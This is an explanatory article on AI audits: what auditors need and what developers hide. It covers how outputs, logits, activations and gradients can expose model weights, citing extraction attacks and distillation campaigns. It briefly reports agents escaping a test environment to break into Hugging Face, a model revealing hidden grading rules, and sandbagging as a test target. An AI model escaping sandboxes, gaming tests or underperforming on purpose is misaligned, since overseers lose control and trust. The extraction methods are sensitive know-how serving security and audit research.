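# Sharing verification data with a third party without exposing the underlying AI model

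## What an auditor needs and what a developer keeps secret

An AI audit is an outside check on an AI system or on its developer's claims about it. The developer is the organisation that owns the model and wants to keep it secret. The auditor is any outside party that tests the model or checks a claim about it, such as a government institute, a research group or a customer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe audits of the most capable systems as independent verification of a company's safety and security claims, and they think auditors need deep access to non-public information.

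*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how auditors ask for more access and companies resist, because access can expose trade secrets and personal data. In a recent example it gives, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers then carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions settled in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

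### How a language model produces a reply

A large language model consists of a very big file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and they then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Anyone who has both the weights and the program can run the model.

Inference is the running of a model on an input. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. It turns each token into a row of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and sends the row through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the row with some of the weights and with information from earlier tokens, and passes on a new row of the same length. These intermediate numbers are the activations. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives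 a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ is a setting: a low value piles almost all the probability on the top-scoring token and a high value spreads it out. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds. Two honest runs on the same prompt can therefore end in different replies.

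### Hashes and signatures

A hash function computes a short digest from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest whether the file holds one sentence or all the weights of a large model. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and nobody has a practical way to find a file that matches a given digest, or two files that share one. A developer can therefore publish the digest of its weights without revealing them, and anyone who later gets the file can recompute the digest and compare. But this comparison requires the file, which the developer will not hand over.

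Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer computes a digital signature from a digest of the data, using a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. The recipient can also present it to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. It does not show that the data is true, because a developer can also sign a false test score.

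### Three claims to check

Audits often run together three claims that can come apart:

- The identity claim: the model under test is the one the developer says it is, usually the one customers use.
- The output claim: that model, on these prompts, really produced these replies.
- The property claim: the model has the quality that someone ascribes to it, for example that it refuses to help with weapons.

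A model's name is weak evidence for the identity claim. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an outside company that hosts an openly available model. Its customers cannot tell whether it serves that model, an altered version, a distilled one (a model trained to imitate the original's outputs) or something else entirely. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, which tempts developers to present one and deploy the other. Even if the two match at the time of the audit, the company may later adjust its systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can make the audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

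Goyal and colleagues tested the output claim by training 1,500 small classifiers and simulating a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector's ability to identify the swapped answers depended on its access to the model's internals, and access to the early layers helped most. Because the classifiers were small, the result is weak evidence of how hard a swapped chatbot reply would be to spot. It does show that a reported answer can be a real output of the right model but belong to a different input.

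The property claim can be false even when the other two are true, because the test itself may be bad. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of its tasks that one OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. Proving that a SWE-bench score was computed correctly would not have fixed those defects.

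### The mutual privacy problem

Secrecy runs in both directions. Bucknall and colleagues express this with sets. Let $I_M$ be what the model owner (the developer) knows and $I_E$ what the evaluator (the auditor) knows. Each has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, which contains what it needs from the other: $R_E \subset I_M$ for the auditor and $R_M \subset I_E$ for the developer. A privacy problem exists if the auditor needs something that the developer hides,

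$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset,$$

or if the developer needs something that the auditor hides, $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. If both overlaps contain something, the problem is mutual. (The paper's own verbal gloss on the first formula swaps the two parties, but the definitions of the sets leave no doubt about which way round it goes.)

The paper counts facts, know-how, and access to a model or dataset as information, along with assurances, such as the assurance that what the other side handed over is accurate. Assurances can take the place of access to private information. An auditor who wants to know that the tested version is the deployed version needs only a reason to believe that the two match, not the weights, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary version number could help. Much of the work on verification tries to reduce what auditors need in this way, until it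 no longer includes anything developers keep private.

The table sets out the main items that Bucknall and colleagues discuss.

| Held by | Item | Why the holder guards it | Why the other side wants it or something close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Training costs tens of millions of dollars or more; thieves could misuse a stolen model | Some tests read or change the model's internals |
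| Developer | Architecture | Rivals could copy design improvements | It helps to explain the behaviour that a test turns up |
| Developer | Sampling methods | Elaborate ways of generating replies raise performance | They are part of the system under test |
| Developer | Safeguards | Details help people to get round them | Auditors compare the model with and without them |
| Developer | Training data | Cost, personal data, copyright claims | Auditors look for overlap with the test |
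| Auditor | Test prompts | Exposure spoils the test; some contain dangerous material | The developer wants to know that the auditor stays within agreed bounds |
| Auditor | Scoring methods | The developer could tune the model to the score | The developer could help to improve the test |

The auditor also needs to keep its test prompts secret. A developer rarely needs to read them, but it wants assurance that the auditor is not misusing its access, and the simplest way to get that is to watch everything the auditor does, including the prompts it sends. Most audits already make this possible because they run through an API, a connection to servers that the developer operates, and those servers receive each prompt in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) observes that contracts and promises not to log the traffic still rest on trust. Sending the weights to the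 auditor would protect the prompts but expose the model, and Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark.

There is a case for auditors telling developers more about their methods. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to probe their own models, but argue that deeper access would give auditors much of the same benefit without compromising their independence.

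### Why test prompts need secrecy

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall answers it could not have worked out, and its score then overstates its ability.

*Benchleaking*, as some researchers now call it, has become easy to see. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test and their official answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item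 as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. It could perhaps have solved some of those items unaided, so 68.55 is better read as a lower bound on its ability. OpenAI found the same problem in leading commercial models. One of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google could each reproduce the official fix or exact wording for some SWE-bench tasks.

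Recitation proves that a model has seen a test, but not how much that raised its score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the score, but around a hundred raised it sharply. The gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got a different result with two larger models. Singh wrote new four-option tasks in which only a secret fact determined the right option, and taught each model the facts for half the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and almost all of that gain remained when the tasks were paraphrased. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had memorised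 whole solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned short facts that hold however the task is phrased. An auditor whose prompts have leaked therefore cannot rely on rewording them. Writing new ones works better. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models showed far fewer signs of memorisation on newly generated questions than on existing public tests.

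Scoring rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Across 63 tasks, an automatic judge found possible traces of hidden rules in 14.3% of this model's ordinary attempts, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. The regulators had the right car and real readings, but the property claim was still false.

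None of these studies found a developer taking prompts from an auditor's traffic. The documented leaks mostly concern tests that anyone could download. Hiding private prompts from developers is a precaution, because an auditor cannot check what happens to a prompt once it reaches the developer's servers. Some prompts also need protection because their contents could be misused. For example, a test of knowledge about cyberattacks may contain material that would help an attacker.

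### A running case

This invented example uses round numbers to make the methods easy to compare. A developer has a model with 400 billion weights, each stored in one byte. The model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. An auditor has 2,000 private prompts that try to draw out dangerous instructions, and the model answers each with 500 tokens, for a total of one million. A regulator wants to know how many replies break the auditor's rules, but will not see the weights or the prompts.

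The amounts of data differ enormously. The table's figures are calculated assuming two bytes per logit or activation, and include only reply tokens.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 million tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes | about 1.3 terabytes |
| Weights | 400 billion × 1 byte | 400 gigabytes |
| Logits | 1 million tokens × 131,072 numbers × 2 bytes | about 262 gigabytes |
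| Replies | 1 million tokens × 17 bits | about 2.1 megabytes |
| SHA-256 digest of the weights | fixed length | 32 bytes |
| Result | one count from 0 to 2,000 | 11 bits |

An item's size limits how much information it can reveal, so an 11-bit count cannot leak 400 gigabytes of weights. Below that limit, size is a poor guide to how much an item reveals, because some numbers reveal far more about a model than others. Outsiders can use logits, for example, to work out parts of a model's design (an extraction attack).

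Any method of giving the regulator its count can be judged by what the parties share, what the shared material reveals, and whom the regulator must still trust. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends the prompts through the developer's API and reports the count. The developer sees all 2,000 prompts, the auditor receives a million tokens of replies, and the regulator receives only the count, which fits in 11 bits. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the replies reveal only how the model behaves. The regulator has to trust the developer to run the model that customers use, return its real replies and keep no copy of the prompts. It also has to trust the auditor to have written a sound test and counted honestly.

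## What a model's outputs reveal about it

In the running case, the auditor ended up with a million tokens of replies and the regulator with a single count. Many auditors want more than replies. A developer could also give them the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, the full list of logits, the activations, or the gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. Token for token, text reveals more about the model than a verdict does, logits reveal more than text, and gradients reveal more than logits. But quantity also matters, and a hundred million text replies can be worth more to a rival than a few lists of logits.

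### Confidence scores and verdicts

Researchers were extracting models from their outputs well before modern chatbots existed. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied online services from Amazon, BigML and others that trained a model on a customer's data and answered queries about new cases. The services returned a class, such as spam or not spam, and a confidence score.

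The simplest of these models, logistic regression, multiplies each of $d$ input numbers $x$ by a weight $w$, adds a constant $\beta$ and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who sends $x$ and gets back $p$ can undo the squeezing:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The right-hand side has $d+1$ unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation in them. So $d+1$ suitably chosen queries determine the whole model, no matter how much data it was trained on. For example, if a model with one input returns 0.5 for $x=0$ and 0.9 for $x=1$, then $\beta=0$ and $w=\ln 9\approx 2.2$.

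Tramèr and colleagues copied the logistic models they tested with 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. On Amazon's live service, they trained a digit recogniser in their own account to stand in for a victim's, then copied it perfectly with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

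Returning the class without the score slowed extraction but did not stop it. The researchers needed up to 100 times more queries, yet their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. An attacker who chooses the inputs can look for points where the answer flips, and enough of those points show where the model's boundary between classes lies.

The regulator in the running case cannot do this, because it gets one count over prompts that someone else chose. A service that returned a verdict on any prompt, without limit, would be riskier because it would gradually reveal which prompts the model refuses and which it doesn't, helping people who want to get around the refusals.

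### Reply text and distillation

Nobody knows how to calculate a large model's weights from its replies, but the replies make good training examples. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's replies to a set of prompts and trains a weaker model to produce the same replies. The strong model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student has different weights, and perhaps a different architecture, but behaves like the teacher on the kinds of prompts the developer collected. Developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models.

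AI developers object when a rival covertly trains a model on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

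By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
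| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they can change considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers an earlier letter to the US Senate, which put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million for April to June. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it has long supported export restrictions against China. The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News' questions when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the companies' gains were "substantial", but Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

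Three US security agencies have since made the same accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and dates the campaigns to at least late 2024. This is probably not fully independent evidence, because the agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' own records. The scale of the activity is still hard to doubt, but the benefit to the six companies is less certain.

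The main target of these campaigns was the long reasoning that current models write before they answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary or a coded reference in its place. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into the original reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests to find ones that would extract the reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Auditors would also like to read this reasoning because it can help explain an answer, but developers now guard it more closely than any other text.

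Anthropic says Moonshot also forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its own Kimi model. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, Moonshot misidentified the model to those customers, and the replies contained no sign of it.

The audit in the running case produces 2,000 replies, half of one percent of Xiaomi's total. In Anthropic's own experiments, fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested still produced significant gains, so a small number is not automatically safe. But if the model is already on sale, anyone can buy far more text than the auditor holds, so the audit adds almost no risk. It adds more risk for an unreleased model, since the auditor's transcripts may be the only ones outside the company.

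Defences against distillation can also interfere with audits. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. An auditor who sends thousands of systematic prompts through an ordinary account looks much like a distiller, so they could measure a worse model than customers get.

### Top log-probabilities

Some APIs return each token along with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the few highest-scoring tokens. Bucknall and colleagues point out that auditors can use probabilities to see directly how often the model would give an answer, which otherwise takes many repeated runs. Auditors also need probabilities to calculate some standard measures, such as the Brier score, which compares a model's probabilities with what turns out to be true.

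Five numbers out of a vocabulary of 131,072 look harmless. The trouble comes from another common feature, logit bias, which lets a customer add a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the replies. A customer can use it to lift any token into the visible top five. The bias distorts the probabilities, but in a way that is easy to remove. A log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so the term cancels when the customer compares two tokens:

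$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$$

The customer then corrects for the known bias to get the true difference between the two logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit, up to one unknown constant added to all of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented this method at about the same time.

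Hiding the log-probabilities makes recovering the logits harder but not impossible. If the API shows only the chosen token, a customer can raise another token's logit bias until that token is chosen instead, and the bias needed reveals the gap between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per logit this way, compared with a quarter of a query when the API showed the top five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to get the full set of log-probabilities from an API that doesn't offer logit bias.

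### Full logits

The full list is valuable because of the last step in a language model. Let $h$ be the final row of activations, which has $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width. Let $W$ be the output matrix, which has a row of $d$ weights for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The logits are

$$z = Wh$$

The model computes the $V$ entries of the list $z$ from only $d$ numbers. Every list it can produce is a linear combination of the same $d$ columns of $W$, so all the lists lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, however many prompts anyone sends.

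Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A prompt whose final activations are $(1, 2)$ gives the logits $(1, 2, 3, 0)$, and a prompt with activations $(3, 1)$ gives $(3, 1, 4, 5)$. A third prompt, with activations $(2, -1)$, gives $(2, -1, 1, 5)$, which is the second list of logits minus the first. An outsider who sees only the logits will find that every new list is a weighted sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model's width is 2.

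With a real model, the outsider collects many lists and counts how many are independent. Rounding makes a direct count unreliable, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions and measures how much of the data lies along each. These measurements drop sharply after the $d$-th direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. Their estimates for four other open models were also within one or two of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they got 757 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

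The same calculation recovers the output matrix, though not quite uniquely. The outsider gets $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix, and no amount of further output will reveal $G$ completely, because

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

Mixing the columns of the matrix and unmixing the activations to match leaves every logit unchanged, so the logits alone leave the matrix ambiguous. Khilar (2026) explains how to narrow this ambiguity in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. Most current models rescale $h$ to a fixed length before the last multiplication, so its possible values lie on a sphere. The matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape determines the matrix except for a rotation. If each weight is stored in one byte, as in the running case, it might in principle be possible to determine the rotation too, because very few rotations would turn every weight into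 one of the 256 allowed values. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility but note that the search is very hard in general.

In the running case, the output matrix has 131,072 × 8,192 weights, or about 1.07 billion, which is about 0.27% of the model's 400 billion. An outsider needs roughly 8,192 independent lists to recover it. Each reply supplies 500 lists, so 17 replies could be enough. An auditor with full logits for 1% of the test could therefore work out the model's width and, up to the ambiguity above, its output matrix.

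The other 99.73% of the weights stay hidden, and nobody can run a model with its output matrix alone. But whoever has the matrix can convert any full list of logits back into the final activations, up to the same ambiguity, so sharing full logits comes close to sharing one layer's activations. Finlayson and colleagues add that full outputs help outsiders reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a developer places before a customer's text.

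An auditor can often work with fewer logits. A multiple-choice test needs only the logits of the four answer letters, which can't reveal a width of 8,192. More generally, the width stays hidden as long as the developer releases logits for fewer tokens than the width, however many prompts the auditor sends.

### Results on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every width they recovered was correct.

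| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024), Carlini et al. recovered the final projection matrix only for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths they had found for the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

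Finlayson and colleagues, who had no such agreement, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 for less than $1,000 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider than it is. From that width they inferred that the model had about 7 billion weights, unless its design runs only some of them on each token. Developers care about the width because it gives rivals a rough idea of a model's size and therefore of its cost.

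OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the expense to deter attackers. They estimated that getting one full list from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 20,000 calls if the API returns log-probabilities and 800,000 if it doesn't. They doubted that this would work for long. Once someone has collected enough lists to know the $d$-dimensional space, about $d$ entries of any new list determine the rest, so getting it takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000. They also thought the leak could benefit customers, since the space is a kind of signature that can show which model is answering.

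### Extraction in 2026

More recent attacks recover the output layer more exactly, but not the layers before it. Probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that floating-point rounding reveals this common amount.

Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so they store large numbers more coarsely than small ones. With three digits, for example, 98.3 is stored exactly but 100.3 is rounded to 100. If two tokens have logits of 96 and 95, and a customer adds biases of 2 and 3.3, the totals are 98 and 98.3, so the second token wins. If both logits were 2 higher, the totals would be 100 and 100.3. Both would round to 100, and the first token might win the tie. The model's reply can therefore differ between the two cases,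 even though both cases have the same probabilities before the bias.

Chen and Gong used this effect to recover the complete output matrix of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the usual ambiguity, while seeing only the chosen tokens. Their method requires logit bias, scores that stay the same from one run to the next, and a model that always picks the top-scoring token. In their tests, the server removed the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which takes little compute.

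Adding noise to the logits protects the matrix better than the width. On Khilar's toy model, the width remained visible even when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew with the noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest padding the output with small fake directions instead, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes hiding the width by deliberately disturbing the logits, using methods borrowed from watermarking.

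Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to deeper layers, and Khilar argues that the obstacle is fundamental. In one toy model, the inputs to a layer used only 8 of 64 possible directions. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix without changing any output, so no attack could recover those weights from outputs. Real models probably use many more directions, so the proportion of unrecoverable weights will differ. A working imitation does not need to reproduce weights that never affect the output, so this result limits exact theft much more than it limits distillation.

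### Activations

Sharing activations can expose the weights of a model's deeper layers. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply one list of numbers to produce another, $y = Wx$. An outsider who sees only the final output knows neither $x$ nor $y$ for a matrix in the middle of the model. Someone who sees both for enough different inputs can solve for $W$ with basic algebra.

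Suppose a $2 \times 2$ matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(5, 6)$ and $(1, 0)$ into $(3, 1)$. Subtracting one from the other shows that it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 5)$. The results for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are the columns of the matrix, so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a matrix $W$ has $d$ columns. If the columns of $X$ are $d$ independent inputs and the columns of $Y$ are the matching outputs, then $Y = WX$, so $W = YX^{-1}$. Because the inputs are known, this determines $W$ exactly. The same principle has worked on language models. Carlini and colleagues note that Zanella-Béguelin and others showed in 2021 that they could extract a private final layer on top of a public model, since anyone could compute that layer's inputs by running the public part.

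In the running case, 8,192 independent inputs would again take about 17 replies. The 1.3 terabytes of activations in the earlier table reveal the weights less directly, because they include only the row that passes from each layer to the next, and a layer contains several matrices with non-linear steps between them. An auditor with those rows could not solve for each matrix in a single step, but could treat each of the 80 layers as a separate problem with known inputs and outputs. The million tokens give about 8.2 billion output numbers per layer, against roughly 5 billion weights to find. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution when the equations are non-linear, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the weights being unrecoverable.

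This is awkward for auditors, because activations are also among the most useful data they can get. Bucknall and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals allows stronger tests than its replies alone do, and the swapped-answer experiment in the previous section worked best with access to the early layers.

### Gradients

A gradient can hand over weights with no solving at all. The logit of token $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is one row of the output matrix. If $h$ changes slightly, $z_i$ changes in proportion to $w_i$, so

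$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h} = w_i$$

One gradient gives the auditor 8,192 weights of the running case's model. Tramèr and colleagues used $d+1$ queries to extract a logistic regression, but one query is enough if the service also returns the gradient with respect to the input. That gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$, and the service already returns $p$, so dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives every weight. The constant then follows from $p$, the weights and the input.

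Carlini and colleagues credit Milli and others with showing in 2019 that gradients are also enough to copy certain nonlinear two-layer networks almost bit for bit. The units in these networks output zero until their input passes a threshold. The gradient stays constant until a unit crosses its threshold, then jumps by an amount that reveals that unit's weights. Later researchers estimated the gradients from ordinary outputs by changing the input very slightly. Carlini and colleagues explain that this fails on commercial language models, partly because text consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. An auditor who receives exact gradients from the developer avoids this problem, but the model's size and more complicated layers would still be obstacles to a full copy.

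Gradients with respect to the weights reveal the model's activations. For one token passing through a matrix $W$ with input $x$, each row of the gradient is a multiple of $x$. The full gradient is also as large as the model, with 400 billion numbers in the running example. Auditors mostly want gradients to search automatically for prompts that break a model's safeguards. The developer could run that search on its own machines and return only the prompts it finds, but it would then see the auditor's method.

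### Training data

Predictions can expose a model's training data as well as its weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed this most directly with kernel logistic regression, which stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them. Because those examples are among the model's parameters, solving for the parameters also recovers the examples. The researchers recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits this way.

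Tramèr and colleagues also studied a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack had produced a recognisable picture of a person by searching for the image that the model matched to that person with the highest confidence. It took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first used about 41,000 queries to extract an approximate copy of the model, then ran the search on the copy, which required no further queries to the original. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries.

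A language model can leak training data more simply, by repeating it. The base models that recited benchmark questions and their official answers did so in ordinary text, so seeing the leak required no access to scores or internals. In an audit, any of the 2,000 replies might likewise contain a memorised passage with someone's personal details. The auditor would then hold data that the developer never meant to share, although the regulator's count would contain none of it.

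## Access levels, contracts and legal powers

Auditors want access to activations and gradients, which can expose a model's weights, so they have to negotiate how much they see with the developer, who usually decides case by case. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no international standard for third-party access. The report, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Google supported the project.

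### Three levels of access

An auditor with black-box access sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access adds all of them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that the auditor's time and the information the developer shares about the model matter too. It combines these with the type of model access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one below.

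In the table, fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples, which changes a model's behaviour without training it again from scratch. A safety filter is a separate program that screens prompts or replies and blocks dangerous ones.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it before release, read its written reasoning, try a version without refusal training, turn safety filters on and off | Topics left out of the training data, hidden instructions, safety measures, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
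| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune it on the auditor's own data, change the sampling, see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, sampling settings, tool configurations | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and how well safeguards hold under attack |
| AL3, white-box | See and change activations, use gradients and full logits, fine-tune towards any goal, inspect the filters directly | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Behaviour that may never show in replies, such as deliberate underperformance |

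Even AL1 gives an auditor much more than an ordinary customer account does. If the model in the running case refused all 2,000 prompts, an auditor with a customer account would not know whether it was unable to give dangerous instructions or had the ability but was trained to refuse. Testing a version without refusal training would help a lot to answer that. But an auditor can try only a limited number of prompts, and Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to catch little beyond obvious weaknesses.

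AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose the model answers a certain prompt with dangerous instructions once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who sends that prompt 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the answer, because $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If the developer's system will score text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can instead take one dangerous reply and use the log-probabilities of its tokens to calculate the chance of that exact reply in a single run. However, a dangerous answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and each calculation covers only one. A short fine-tuning run can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, and its behaviour afterwards is a better guide to the most it could do if misused.

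Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but draw the boundaries differently. They put the model's raw written reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1, and full logits at AL2 instead of AL3. Their AL3 covers reading and changing the weights themselves. At that level, Charnock and colleagues ask only for activations, gradients and logits, which they point out an API can supply while the weights stay on the developer's servers. So "AL2 access" doesn't mean much without a list of what the auditor could access. In the running case, the definition used could determine whether the auditor can work out the output matrix from 17 replies.

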